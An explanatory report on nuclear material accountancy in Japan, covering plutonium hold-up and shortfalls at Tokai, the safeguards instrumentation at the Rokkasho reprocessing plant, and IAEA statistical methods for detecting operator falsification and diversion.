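Even if everything had worked, a monthly balance would have been slow for a timeliness goal of one month, because laboratory analysis and interpretation added to the wait for the next cut-off. In 2004 the IAEA concluded that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities in Japan, and it replaced the fixed monthly inspections at Tokai with random ones at short notice. This kept the operator from preparing for a known date, but it didn't guarantee a check every month.

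### Plutonium in the glove boxes

The main fuel plant at Tokai, the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, started up in 1988, and powder began to stick inside its glove boxes almost at once. The operator and Los Alamos developed instruments that measured this stuck powder, called hold-up, from outside the boxes by detecting neutrons. In May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, disclosed that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up, nearly nine significant quantities.

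Contemporary accounts agree on the total but not on where the plutonium was. Some newspapers reported that all 70 kg came from three boxes. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) puts 43 kg in three of the 17 boxes and gives the designers' expected amount as about 1.5 kg per box. If so, most of the excess was in those three boxes. The other 14 held about 27 kg, or just under 2 kg each, which is not far from the expected amount.

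Whether the plutonium was "unaccounted for" depends on what counts as inventory. Japanese officials insisted that they knew where it was and that inspectors had verified it in April during a routine monthly inspection. On that view, the plutonium was on hand but poorly measured. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes it as about 69 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) and puts the overall measurement uncertainty at about 15%.

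The inspectors had the same difficulty either way. An error of 15% on 69 kg is about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. The official error of 10% is about 7 kg, just under a significant quantity, but if that 10% is a standard deviation, inspectors who want 95% confidence have to allow for about 11 kg. So even if they believed that nearly all of the plutonium was in the boxes, they could not rule out that somebody had taken enough for a bomb.

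North Korea, then under pressure over its own plutonium, accused the IAEA of a double standard and of having been unaware of the hold-up. The IAEA circulated the complaint to its members as *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). The charge of ignorance is weak. According to Nuclear Monitor, the Nuclear Control Institute got the 70 kg figure from the IAEA. The institute's letter to the US Secretary of State, which the circular quotes, mentions that the IAEA had already told Japan that the plant needed a clean-out. But Japanese officials admitted that they had known about the problem since 1988 and had left the hold-up out of the plant's published plutonium total.

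The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the glove boxes, take out the powder and analyze it chemically, but PNC refused until the case became public, and the IAEA had lacked the leverage to force it. PNC then shut the plant down, replaced old glove boxes and installed better instruments, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kg, which Kuperman and colleagues point out was still not below one significant quantity. Most of the 11.8 kg gain in Japan's 2004 accounts came from old glove-box residue, which suggests that part of the problem lasted much longer.

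NRTA was probably not in routine use at the plant while the powder was building up. *Systems Work for PFPF Near-Real-Time Accounting* (Pillay, Picard and colleagues, 1990) describes a system that PNC and Los Alamos were designing by 1990, but the IAEA introduced the method at Japanese MOX plants only in the mid-1990s. On average the hold-up grew by about 1 kg a month. If the operator had left it out of the inventory, a monthly running total would have shown a persistent loss and passed one significant quantity in well under a year. Separate balances for parts of the production line might also have helped locate the three bad boxes. But the operator already knew that powder was accumulating, and inspectors were already coming every month. They needed a more precise measurement of what was in the boxes, which more frequent balances would not have provided.

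Scrap at Tokai posed the same problem. Kuperman and colleagues cite press reports from the mid-1990s that this leftover fuel material contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, and much of it was too impure to measure well with neutron instruments. Even at the best average error of 10%, the uncertainty on 150 kg is 15 kg, so the smallest detectable loss under the 3.29 rule is about 49 kg. In 1998 PNC agreed to a five-year program to make the scrap more uniform so that inspectors could analyze it chemically.

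### The 206 kg shortfall

On 28 January 2003, Japan's science ministry told the country's Atomic Energy Commission that the Tokai reprocessing plant had accumulated a shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium since it opened. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that this was enough for 25 bombs and that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977. The shortfall was about 3% of the plant's lifetime output, or an average of 8 kg a year.

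This was a shipper/receiver difference (the power companies' figures minus the plant's own), not MUF. MEXT's follow-up report, *核燃料サイクル開発機構東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), gives it as the cumulative total from 1977 to the end of September 2002. The comparison ends at the input accountability tank, before any plutonium is separated, so the figure is not the gap between expected and finally separated plutonium that Kuperman and colleagues, like some of the press, describe.

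A working group of the government, the operator and the IAEA looked for the causes. By 1 April it had accounted for 147 kg, and the ministry cut the official figure to 59 kg.

| Explanation | Plutonium | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filter washings that went to the waste tanks without passing through the input tank | 106 kg | Analysis of the liquid waste, plus an estimate for waste already sent to be turned into glass |
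| Radioactive decay between the power station and the input tank | 29 kg | Evaluation of decay before 1994, which the operator had not previously subtracted |
| Plutonium stuck to hulls, the empty pieces of cladding | 12 kg | Neutron measurements |
| Remainder | 59 kg | Put down to errors in measurement and calculation |

Most of the discrepancy came from the route the filter washings took. After dissolving the fuel, the operator filtered out fine solids that the acid had left behind, then washed the filters and sent the washings straight to the high-level waste tanks. The plutonium in them was therefore included in the power station's shipping records but never reached the input tank, where the plant made its first measurement. The working group found 94 kg in the waste tanks and estimated that another 17 kg had already gone to the glass-making plant, for a rounded total of 110 kg. It then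 subtracted 4 kg that had been measured in the input tank and had come out of the extraction process as waste.

Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could derive figures this precise from materials that are so hard to measure. Their doubt is reasonable, because the ministry explains the methods but gives no error margins. The hull measurement, for example, detects neutrons that come mainly from curium, then estimates the plutonium from the ratio of the two elements in the dissolved fuel. Ehinger and Johnson note that specialists still disagree about whether the ratio in the hulls is the same. They also consider the plutonium in undissolved solids virtually impossible to quantify, though they believe the amounts are very small. This is a problem for the ministry's explanation, which relies largely on filter washings.

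Still, the main explanation of where the plutonium went has independent support. The IAEA had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks, and according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003), the agency expected the corrected figures to match its own verification data. It then confirmed the revised total. The explanation therefore looks sound, but relying on the figures to within a few kilograms would be unwise.

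The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities. The ministry considered it reasonable because it was only about 0.9% of the plutonium processed. That is a fair argument about measurement error, but it doesn't rule out that someone took some of the 59 kg. The ministry also relied on inspections, surveillance and checks of the plant's design to conclude that no plutonium had been diverted.

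NRTA was in use at the plant by the time of the announcement, whichever starting date is correct, but it was applied to the wrong part of the plant. It covered the main process area, where the account opens with the measurement in the input tank. Some of the plutonium had stayed in the hulls or decayed before that point, and the filter washings bypassed the tank. Closing the process balance every day would have made no difference, but regular measurements of the waste tanks would have shown far more plutonium than the accounts allowed for.

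Each batch of fuel gives a new shipper/receiver difference as soon as the operator has measured it, so no one had to wait for a yearly balance either. Researchers later found biases specific to each type of reactor in Tokai's historical data, which a single batch would not reveal. The IAEA has since changed its method at Tokai to compare the plant's measurements with data from the companies that made the fuel, leaving out the reactor calculations that it can't verify. The slow part was correcting the books. The revised accounts came almost seven years after the agreement to sample the waste, and the ministry conceded that this was too long.

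### Emptying the plant

The operator stopped reprocessing in 2007 to strengthen the buildings against earthquakes and never restarted it. New safety rules came into force after the Fukushima accident, and in 2014 the operator decided to close the plant for good. By then Tokai had reprocessed 1,140 tonnes of fuel. Decommissioning is expected to take 70 years, according to Kato, Shimizu and colleagues in *The Effort for the nuclear material recovery from the reprocessing process*.

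The plant shut down abruptly in 2007, so uranium and plutonium stayed in the equipment for some 15 years. The operator removed what was recoverable between June 2022 and February 2024, in an operation called the flush-out. It began with powder that had collected around the fuel-cutting machine. It dissolved ten batches of about 30 kg each, which would contain roughly 3 kg of plutonium in all if the powder was the usual one percent plutonium. The solution then went through the input accountability tank and on to the waste tanks, so this time the operator measured the plutonium before it became waste.

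This powder had been lying next to the cutting machine, and it accounted for a little of the shipper/receiver difference that had been attributed to measurement error. The power companies' figures included its plutonium, but the powder had not reached the input tank. When it did, the operator recorded a negative difference and the plant's cumulative shortfall fell.

During this first stage, the operator calculated an interim MUF for the main process area every month and sent it to the IAEA and Japan's nuclear regulator. The calculation was harder than in normal operation. Kato and colleagues write that when the plant ran around the clock, solution flowed steadily and evenly, so the in-process inventory was relatively easy to estimate. (Lovett's field data had suggested a less steady flow.) During the flush-out, the equipment contained plain nitric acid at the start and rinsing liquid at the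 end, with dissolved powder in between. The concentration could be quite different upstream and downstream, which would have made the usual estimate wrong, so the operator added a sampling point in the middle.

The operator next removed the plutonium solution left at the bottom of seven storage tanks. It would normally have gone forward to be made into powder, but now it had to go back through the process area to the waste tanks. The plant had no accountability tank for plutonium moving in that direction, so the operator agreed on a new one with the IAEA and the regulator, and checked its calibration before using it. In the last stage, the operator turned the remaining uranium solution into powder by the plant's normal route.

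Yamamoto and colleagues measured uranium and plutonium in the recovered solutions very precisely, with uncertainties below 0.13% at two standard deviations. They tracked the rinsing until the plutonium concentration was below the target of 10 milligrams per liter. A full 20,000-liter tank at that concentration would still hold 200 grams of plutonium, so the flush-out did not complete the accounting. The operator plans to rinse the process again with alkaline chemicals and will then have to confirm tank by tank that nothing is left.

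## How was Rokkasho equipped for near-real-time accountancy?

Tokai had shown how hard it is to add safeguards to a finished plant. The IAEA started planning safeguards for Japan's next reprocessing plant in 1987, six years before construction began. The plant, in the village of Rokkasho in Aomori Prefecture, northeastern Japan, belongs to Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL). The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) gives its capacity as 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The example plant has the same capacity, and Tokai handled about an eighth as much fuel. If Rokkasho's measurements had the same percentage errors as Tokai's, its errors in kilograms would be about eight times as large.

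The IAEA had never safeguarded a commercial plant of this size, and other countries were concerned about whether it could. Their concern led to LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing), a forum that ran from 1988 to 1992, largely at the Japanese government's expense. It brought together more than 50 specialists from Japan, France, Germany, Britain, the United States, the IAEA and the European Communities. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, write that the forum recognized at the outset that the available measurements were not sensitive or reliable enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity in time.

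LASCAR still recommended NRTA, but with more accurate measurements and additional measures to back it up. Unattended instruments would follow the material through the plant continuously, so that inspectors could tell whether JNFL was running the process as it had declared. This process monitoring became what Johnson and Ehinger call the "center piece" of safeguards at Rokkasho, whether or not it makes up for the weak statistics. The forum also recommended early design information from the operator, computers to collect and evaluate the data, and an on-site laboratory for inspectors. It recommended two independent kinds of containment and surveillance in stores and other places where remeasuring is difficult. Some of these measures proved more expensive and technically harder than the forum had expected.

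### Why every ten days

The ten-day interval at Rokkasho is partly due to a limitation of the plant's plumbing. Staff can't sample the tanks of dissolved fuel by hand, so an automatic system does it. At a sampling bench, a needle pierces the seal of an evacuated vial, and the vacuum draws in solution from the selected tank. The vial then travels to the laboratory through aluminum pipes at 20 meters a second. The plant has 23 benches in six buildings, each serving up to 24 tanks.

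The system is better than any before it, but it has limited ability to sample several tanks at once, and the operator has to schedule samples well in advance, which is a problem for inspections that depend on surprise. To check a monthly inventory, inspectors would choose tanks at random at the cut-off time and compare their own results with the operator's. At Rokkasho they could not get enough samples for this to be statistically adequate, so the IAEA decided to check the in-process inventory about three times a month, with fewer samples each time.

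Suppose, as a made-up example, that the operator has given a false figure for one of 25 tanks. If inspectors could sample 15 tanks at a single monthly cut-off, they would have a 60% chance of including that tank. If they can sample only five, the chance is 20%. Three rounds of five, with a new random choice each time, raise it to 49% if one tank's figure is false in every round. If the operator falsified only one of the three inventories, the chance would still be 20%, but an accurate inventory ten days later would show that the plutonium was missing.

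More frequent inventories help only if the results arrive quickly. The IAEA and Japan have jointly run a laboratory at Rokkasho since 2005, and most of the inspectors' samples reach it through the pneumatic pipes. Without this laboratory, the samples would have to go in small dried portions to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Ehinger and Johnson rate the two laboratories' results as equally good.

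The operator also has to produce its own figures almost immediately, even if some of them come from process-control instruments. JNFL planned and simulated the inventory procedure extensively, and it schedules the cut-off for a time when most of the plutonium is in tanks that inspectors can check, but it still could not sample all the necessary tanks at once. Johnson and Ehinger suggest that future plants should measure solutions inside the tanks instead. Rokkasho's tank instruments already measure volume and density, but not plutonium concentration, so the accounts still depend on laboratory analysis.

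### From the fuel pond to the process tanks

The inspectors' equipment starts where the fuel arrives. Inspectors monitor the storage ponds with twelve overhead cameras and use six underwater cameras to check that the transport casks leave empty. In the canals between the unloading area and the ponds, neutron and gamma detectors register each passing fuel assembly and its direction. Used reactor hardware without fuel also gives off gamma rays but no neutrons, so inspectors can tell it apart from fuel assemblies.

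When an assembly leaves the pond for cutting, four units that combine a camera with radiation detectors track it to the machine. Cameras can also read its identity number before it is cut. Up to this point, inspectors are doing item accounting. After cutting, the fuel dissolves and the hulls go into drums. Three neutron counters on each of the two hull lines estimate how much plutonium remains in the hulls. They use the same curium method as at Tokai, which relies on the same disputed assumption.

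The dissolved fuel then enters the main process, where the NRTA balance depends most on tank measurements. The operator's control system monitors hundreds of vessels, and the IAEA judged that a little under 100 mattered for safeguards. It gave the 12 most important its best instruments, which were very accurate pressure gauges connected directly to the dip tubes. During commissioning, these measured volume to within 0.05%. In a 20,000-liter tank, that is an error of 10 liters, which would contain 20 grams of plutonium at the concentration of freshly dissolved fuel. Sampling and chemical analysis are probably larger sources of error in such a tank than the volume measurement.

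The input and output accountability tanks have an extra check on the air bubbling through their dip tubes, because a disturbed airflow would give a false pressure reading. Another 80 vessels have mainly ordinary industrial sensors. The operator uses the same sensors to run the plant, and a splitter sends a copy of each signal to the inspectors. How far inspectors can rely on these shared sensors depends on authentication.

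These readings are also used for solution monitoring, which tracks the tanks between inventories. Inspectors at Tokai had mostly looked at graphs, but Rokkasho has software that divides the readings into events, such as filling, mixing and emptying, and raises an alarm if an event differs from the reference pattern for that tank. The software also compares connected tanks. If one tank lost 5,000 liters and the tank it feeds gained only 4,900, the software would show the 100-liter difference within the same transfer, while the balance would show the missing plutonium only after the next cut-off. At 2 grams of plutonium per liter, the loss would be 200 grams, far too small to stand out in the accounts of a large plant.

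Solution monitoring can therefore detect much smaller losses than the material balance can, but only if they unexpectedly change the level, density or temperature of the solution in a monitored tank. Because it doesn't measure plutonium directly, inspectors would need a sample to detect a change in composition that left the solution's volume and density as expected.

### Powder, canisters and waste

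The last part of the plant turns the purified plutonium and some of the uranium into mixed-oxide powder inside glove boxes. Tokai's hold-up problem arose in its glove boxes. Rokkasho has 142 neutron detectors fixed to its glove boxes, and a computer combines their signals to calculate how much plutonium each box contains. The detectors run continuously, so they can track the powder as it moves along the line, provide an inventory at each cut-off, and measure what remains after the yearly clean-out. During commissioning, staff put known amounts of plutonium into the boxes and adjusted the calibration to match.

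This should prevent plutonium from building up unnoticed for years, but the measurement is still less accurate than weighing and chemical analysis. The system relies on the isotopic composition of the solution that fed the line to convert neutron counts into kilograms, and neutron measurements at Tokai had errors of 10% or more.

Once the finished powder is in cans, three to a canister, the plutonium can be counted again. Inspectors' equipment weighs each canister empty and then full, with an error of less than 0.042%. Neutron detectors measure the plutonium inside, and they are arranged in two rings with different sensitivities to allow a correction for moisture in the powder. Gamma detectors check the operator's declared isotopic composition, and a camera reads the canister's number.

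Neutron detectors and eight cameras then track the canister along the corridors to the store. The store has cameras, more neutron detectors at its entrances and a seal on the back door. As long as the record from this equipment is unbroken, inspectors can accept the original measurement at later inventories, with little or no need to measure the canister again. The plutonium in the store then adds almost nothing to the uncertainty of the ten-day balance.

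Waste is measured less precisely, with methods that Ehinger and Johnson call semi-quantitative. JNFL melts the high-level liquid waste into glass and pours it into steel canisters. Neutron counters estimate the plutonium in each canister from its curium and check that the contents are glass. Water slows neutrons down, so a canister of liquid would give a different ratio of slow to fast neutrons from a canister of glass. The IAEA can end safeguards on plutonium in glass because it is practically impossible to recover, but liquid waste has to stay under safeguards. Other detectors measure crates and drums of less radioactive waste. One of them can detect less than a gram of plutonium in a drum in about 15 minutes.

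Altogether, the plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Inspectors spend a lot of time reviewing the camera images, even with software to help, and Ehinger and Johnson think more inventive automatic systems could have replaced many of the cameras.

### The columns, the evaporator and the neptunium

None of these instruments can directly measure the plutonium inside a working extraction column, and the Karlsruhe workshop had little data to test its models of one. JNFL built a test facility with scale models of a pulse column and of the evaporator that continuously concentrates the plutonium solution. It used the scale models to develop and test formulas that calculate the inventory from flows and other process readings.

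Engineers can stop a model under known conditions and measure what is inside, which they can't easily do with a shielded column full of radioactive solution. But a formula that works for a clean model may be less accurate for a full-size column after years of use, with degraded solvent and crud inside. The plant also has neutron detectors on its extraction equipment, which send signals to the solution-monitoring software and might reveal a gradual build-up of plutonium that the formula missed. Johnson and Ehinger write that hold-up in piping is harder to determine, and they advise future designers to build compact plants with less piping.

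Inspectors also track neptunium, another element that forms in reactor fuel. The operator declares how much should go into each product and waste stream, and inspectors compare this with their samples. This is called flow sheet verification, after the engineers' diagram of the process. Neptunium's route depends on the chemical conditions, so an unexpected amount in one stream would suggest that the operator had changed something without declaring it. The method tests the operator's description of the process, not the plutonium balance. As of 2010, the IAEA applied it only to neptunium, although in principle it would work with other elements.

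### Where the data go

The plant's instruments produce hundreds of signals, far more than inspectors could review by hand. To bring them together, the IAEA developed the integrated inspector information system, or I3S. Based on that experience, Ehinger and Johnson set out what such a system should do. Its central database should receive four kinds of data:

- readings from the instruments and cameras;
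- reports on whether that equipment is working properly;
- the operator's declarations, which should include schedules and operating information as well as the accounts;
- results from the inspectors' laboratory.

The system should have no physical connection to the computers that run the plant, so that it can't interfere with operations. It should check incoming data automatically and alert inspectors to possible discrepancies, schedule changes, completed actions and equipment faults.

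In a hypothetical transfer, the operator declares that 5,000 liters of dissolved fuel will move from one tank to another at 2 p.m. If the level in the first tank doesn't fall until 8 p.m., the system should report a change of schedule. If the declared and measured volumes disagree, it should report a discrepancy. If a pressure gauge stops sending data halfway through, it should report a fault. An inspector should then be able to trace the warning to the original readings and see what happened. Most warnings would presumably have harmless explanations, but someone would still have to find them. The same database should also produce summaries ready for the inspection report.

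The IAEA, the Japanese regulator and Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center hold daily meetings at the plant, and inspectors can visit selected points in the process at short notice to check whether operations match the declarations. Ehinger and Johnson describe 19 kinds of equipment and software but conclude that the most valuable resource was a well-trained inspector who knew the plant.

### What went wrong

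The most serious design flaw was in the input accountability tank. Engineers knew the tank was important and had built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to study how it would perform. The design included sheaths around the dip tubes to hold them steady while the solution was mixed. During trials before the plant processed any spent fuel, air from the tubes collected under the sheaths and caused wrong pressure readings. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, which was slow and expensive.

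If nobody had noticed the fault, the measured volume of every batch of fuel could have been wrong. This was the tank whose systematic error had mattered most in the Karlsruhe workshop's calculations. The repair would also have been much harder after radioactive solution had been through the tank.

Calibrating the tanks was slow, too. Inspectors followed three complete calibration runs for the most important vessels and at least one for the next group, and used the operator's data for the rest. Workers often set up the calibration equipment inside rooms that nobody can enter once the plant is operating. Later calibrations will have to add liquid from outside, sometimes through different pipes from those used originally. Johnson and Ehinger recommend permanent calibration equipment to keep the conditions the same.

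The IAEA started on its information system much too late, after JNFL had settled how it would format and transmit its declarations. JNFL had to change both the format and the transmission method at considerable cost. The operator, the Japanese authorities and the IAEA each needed a data system, and the three systems had to exchange information while remaining independent. Johnson and Ehinger describe designing them when the plant was almost complete as "a costly and frustrating experience, with less than optimal results".

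Some problems remained despite the early start. JNFL gave the IAEA preliminary design information very early, but its contracts made the design difficult to change, and the IAEA could not yet say exactly what it needed. The IAEA's project office had five heads between 1991 and 2006, which probably made this harder. The inspectors' instruments also lacked features to prove that their data were genuine, and adding these later was expensive.

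The operator, JNFL, also needed to improve its own accounting. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japanese authorities and the IAEA jointly audited the plant's accountancy, and a plan to improve the accounting system and the chemical analyses followed. JNFL is to continue the improvements, with periodic checks, even after commercial operation begins.

### What the tests produced

Rokkasho has processed spent fuel only in active tests, which are trial runs with real fuel. *Rokkasho redux* (Suzuki, 2023) dates them to 2006–2008. The tests exposed problems with the furnace that turns high-level waste into glass, and the plant has never entered routine commercial operation. So nobody has yet had to close a balance there every ten days for years, with 40 kg of plutonium passing through each working day.

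There is a published balance for 2007, when the tests were under way. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center gives these figures for the plant, from the separation process to the product store:

| Item | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Inventory at the start of 2007 | 737 kg |
| Separated during the year | +1,880 kg |
| Shipped out | 0 kg |
| Transferred to retained waste | −1.3 kg |
| Nuclear loss | −2.7 kg |
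| Measured discards | −0.2 kg |
| MUF | −1.3 kg |
| Inventory at the end of 2007 | 2,612 kg |

The minus sign in front of the MUF marks an apparent loss, which would be a positive MUF under the usual formula. The figures are increases and decreases in the inventory, and they add up to 2,612 kg only if the 1.3 kg MUF is a decrease.

The apparent loss of 1.3 kg is less than a fifth of a significant quantity and only 0.07% of the plutonium separated that year, but it doesn't show that the plant could have detected a loss of that size. If σMUF had been 1% of the throughput, or about 19 kg, MUF would fall within 1.3 kg of zero by chance about one year in 18. The real uncertainty may well have been smaller, especially as this balance leaves out the cutting and dissolving of the fuel, but a single MUF can't establish that. The figure also covers a whole year, in which the plant separated less than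 a quarter of its design capacity. Judging the ten-day method would require the series of ten-day balances and their uncertainties.

The plant still holds plutonium that must be accounted for. Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *State of Separated Plutonium* puts JNFL's stock at 3,602 kg at the end of 2021, of which 3,329 kg was oxide and most of the rest nitrate. The combined stock at Rokkasho and Tokai has hardly changed since then. Material that stays in sealed canisters is tracked mainly through item accounting.

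### When routine operation might begin

JNFL originally planned to finish the plant in 1997. In late 2023 it hoped to finish in the first half of fiscal 2024 (April to September 2024), but Suzuki suspected it would postpone again. It did so in August 2024, moving the deadline to the end of March 2027. This was the 27th postponement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026).

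A provisional operating plan from January 2026 keeps to that schedule. *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that JNFL expects to separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) confirmed in March that it expected no plutonium to be separated in fiscal 2026.

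The planned start is gradual. The first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium would come from 70 tonnes of fuel, less than Tokai's normal yearly throughput. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *On the Revised Medium-Term Implementation Plan for Spent Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2026) gives 170 tonnes of fuel and 1.4 tonnes of plutonium for fiscal 2028. JNFL expects to reach 400 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030, half the plant's capacity. Even if everything goes to plan, the ten-day balances will not be used at the throughput they were designed for until the 2030s.

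More delay is likely. In May 2026 the governor of Aomori said that completion would "definitely be delayed" again, but the national government insisted that the deadline stood. The dispute was about safety rules that Japan tightened after the Fukushima accident, not about safeguards. The regulator has been reviewing the detailed design since 2020. JNFL had planned to finish explaining the design by November 2025 but didn't finish until 8 June 2026, the newspaper Saitama Shimbun reported. JNFL then needed another three or four months to prepare an amended application, and it was unclear when the review would end. By 3 July the governor was calling for a new and more achievable schedule, according to a Saitama Shimbun headline.

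The furnace is also still a problem. JNFL wants to wait until after the plant is officially complete to prove that it works, and in May it was unclear whether the regulator would agree. The amended application is due in September at the earliest, so completion by March 2027 looks unlikely, and the first plutonium will probably come later than the date in the January plan.

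## How can inspectors trust figures that come from the operator?

A ten-day balance at Rokkasho is useful only if its figures are true, and nearly all of them come from the operator, JNFL. Safeguards generally rely on operators' figures. Inspectors use them to close the balance unless their own measurements differ significantly, as *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)* (Avenhaus, 1981) explains.

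NRTA makes this checking harder because it produces so many figures. A plant with 25 main tanks that closes a balance every ten days over 200 working days has to report 500 tank contents a year and record every transfer. Inspectors can remeasure only some of these. If the operator is helping the state to divert plutonium, it has a reason to falsify the others. The IAEA (1982) accepts in a statistics manual for its inspectors that wrong figures can have innocent causes, but it tells planners to assume that they are deliberate. An inspection planned on that assumption should also catch honest mistakes.

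### Two ways to take plutonium

The IAEA plans for two diversion strategies. The first is diversion into MUF, in which the operator keeps truthful records and relies on measurement error to hide the loss. The second is diversion into D, named after the statistic that can reveal it. The operator takes 8 kg from a tank and, without forging anything, leaves the records unchanged, so it still declares the original amount. The balance then closes perfectly, however small σMUF is, and only a measurement of that tank can show that material is missing.

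The operator can also adjust figures that inspectors rarely check. If it removes 3 kg of plutonium and records an extra 3 kg as waste, MUF doesn't change. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners". They include waste, radioactive decay and corrections to earlier declarations. Waste is convenient for this because it is hard to measure.

How many tanks inspectors need to sample depends on how widely the operator spreads the falsification. The IAEA's approximate formula for the number of samples is

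$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/m}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tanks, $m$ the number with false figures, and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of missing all of them. Suppose 25 tanks should hold 8 kg of plutonium each, and the operator has taken all 8 kg from one of them. For a 90% chance of choosing that tank, inspectors have to sample 23. If the operator has taken 1 kg from each of eight tanks, seven samples are enough. But a crude measurement can tell a tank with no plutonium from one with 8 kg, whereas telling 7 kg from 8 kg takes a better one. Inspectors therefore need a mixture of many quick checks and a few precise ones.

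### Comparing the two sets of figures

To combine these checks, inspectors use the operator-inspector difference statistic, D. For each term in the balance, they subtract their own figure from the operator's. They then add up the differences with the same signs as in the MUF equation:

$$D = d_B + d_X - d_Y - d_E$$

Here $d_B$ is the difference for the opening inventory, $d_X$ for receipts, $d_Y$ for removals and $d_E$ for the closing inventory. Inspectors measure a random sample of each kind of material and scale up the differences they find. Subtracting D from MUF replaces the operator's figures with the inspectors', so MUF − D is the inspectors' estimate of MUF.

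The IAEA manual shows how this works in an example without measurement errors. A plant starts with 1,000 units of material, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should have 700 left. Somebody has taken 100, which leaves 600. The operator can deal with this in several ways:

| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything truthfully | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Closing inventory of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
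| Shipments of 820 and closing inventory of 630 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Opening inventory of 900 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Opening inventory of 900 and closing inventory of 560 | 40 | −60 | 100 |

In the second row, for example, the operator overstates the closing inventory by 100. Because the equation subtracts the closing inventory, D is −100, and MUF − D is 0 − (−100) = 100. MUF − D equals the amount taken no matter how the operator divides the loss between MUF and false figures.

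This works only if the operator makes all the material available for inspection. If somebody takes 100 units before inspectors see the opening inventory, and the operator never declares them, no term in this balance will include them. Inspectors would need another check, such as the shipper/receiver difference. If they haven't measured a kind of material, they have to use the operator's figure for it, so a false figure becomes part of their own estimate.

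### What measurement errors do to the comparison

Measurement errors make all three statistics vary even if nobody has taken anything. For a MOX fuel plant, the manual gives standard deviations of 3.3 kg of plutonium for MUF, 5.2 kg for D and 4.6 kg for MUF − D. MUF − D varies less than D because the operator's measurement errors affect both MUF and D, and largely cancel in the subtraction.

In one of the manual's examples, MUF at this plant is 4.2 kg and D is −3.6 kg. At a 5% false-alarm rate, neither raises an alarm on its own, because MUF would have to exceed 5.4 kg and D would have to be below −8.6 kg. But MUF − D is 7.8 kg, just above its threshold of 7.5 kg, so the combined test does raise an alarm. The size of the loss is still very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.3 kg to 15.4 kg, which is nearly two significant quantities.

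Avenhaus and Leitner (1983) found in *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data* that, over a sequence of balances, inspectors have a better overall chance of detecting a diversion if they weight MUF and D according to their variances than if they use MUF − D. The statistician J. Jaech had suggested this weighting some years before. Earlier work had found MUF − D to be the best combination for a single balance if an operator who diverts material falsifies all the data in each class by a fixed amount.

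Subtracting only 0.31 of D from MUF, the weight that minimizes the variance for the MOX plant, reduces the standard deviation to 2.8 kg. If the operator reports honestly, the loss that inspectors can detect with 95% probability, at a 5% false-alarm rate, falls from about 15 kg to about 9 kg. But if the operator hides the whole loss by falsifying data, only 31% of it shows up in the weighted statistic, and the detectable loss rises to about 30 kg. This weight would be a poor choice against a determined cheat, so inspectors need to choose weights according to which falsifications are possible.

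A sequence of balances limits how an operator can falsify its figures. If the operator overstates its closing inventory by 10 kg, the next balance opens with 10 kg that doesn't exist. The operator then has to overstate the next closing inventory too, or let the loss appear in MUF. Avenhaus and Leitner took account of this need for consistency, because every repetition gives inspectors another opportunity to find the false figure. Their result is about the overall chance of detection, though, and they note that NRTA also has to detect losses quickly. The procedure with the best overall chance of detection may not be the quickest.

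These calculations can also be too optimistic. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos, warns that falsification itself makes D and MUF − D more variable, and can make their distributions far from normal. If inspectors sample five of the 25 tanks in the earlier example, where 8 kg is missing from one, they have a 20% chance of choosing the false tank. If they do, they find a difference of 8 kg, multiply it by five to represent all 25 tanks, and estimate that 40 kg is missing. Otherwise they find nothing. The average estimate is the correct 8 kg, but no single inspection would produce it, so assuming a normal distribution around 8 kg would give the wrong chance of detection.

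Inspectors can also combine MUF and D in a single likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well diversion and honest accounting explain the data. *Use of (D, MUF) and maximum-likelihood methods for detecting falsification and diversion* reports that such a test does better than separate tests on D and MUF when the operator both takes material and falsifies data. *International safeguards for a MOX facility* describes how Los Alamos later adapted tests for sequences of MUF values to MUF − D.

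### Why the operator has to declare first

All of this depends on which side shares its figures first. Ehinger and Johnson describe the rule that the IAEA should normally have the operator's declaration before the operator or the state receives the IAEA's measurements.

Suppose the operator has taken 8 kg from tank A, one of the five tanks that inspectors sampled. If the operator sees the results before it declares its figures, it can report tank A truthfully and add 8 kg to its figure for a tank that inspectors didn't sample. The balance closes, and the operator's figures match the inspectors' for all five sampled tanks. The operator can't move the loss this way if it has to declare its figures first.

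Even an honest operator will be tempted, if it is unsure of a measurement and knows what the inspectors found, to choose the value that agrees with theirs. D would then be close to zero even if the operator's measurements were poor, and the IAEA could no longer use the differences to judge how good those measurements are.

The rule is practical only if the operator declares its figures quickly. Some plants send operating data to a secure electronic mailbox almost as soon as they have them. A fuel fabrication plant, for example, might do this daily. Inspectors can then arrive at short notice and check the plant against what the operator has already declared.

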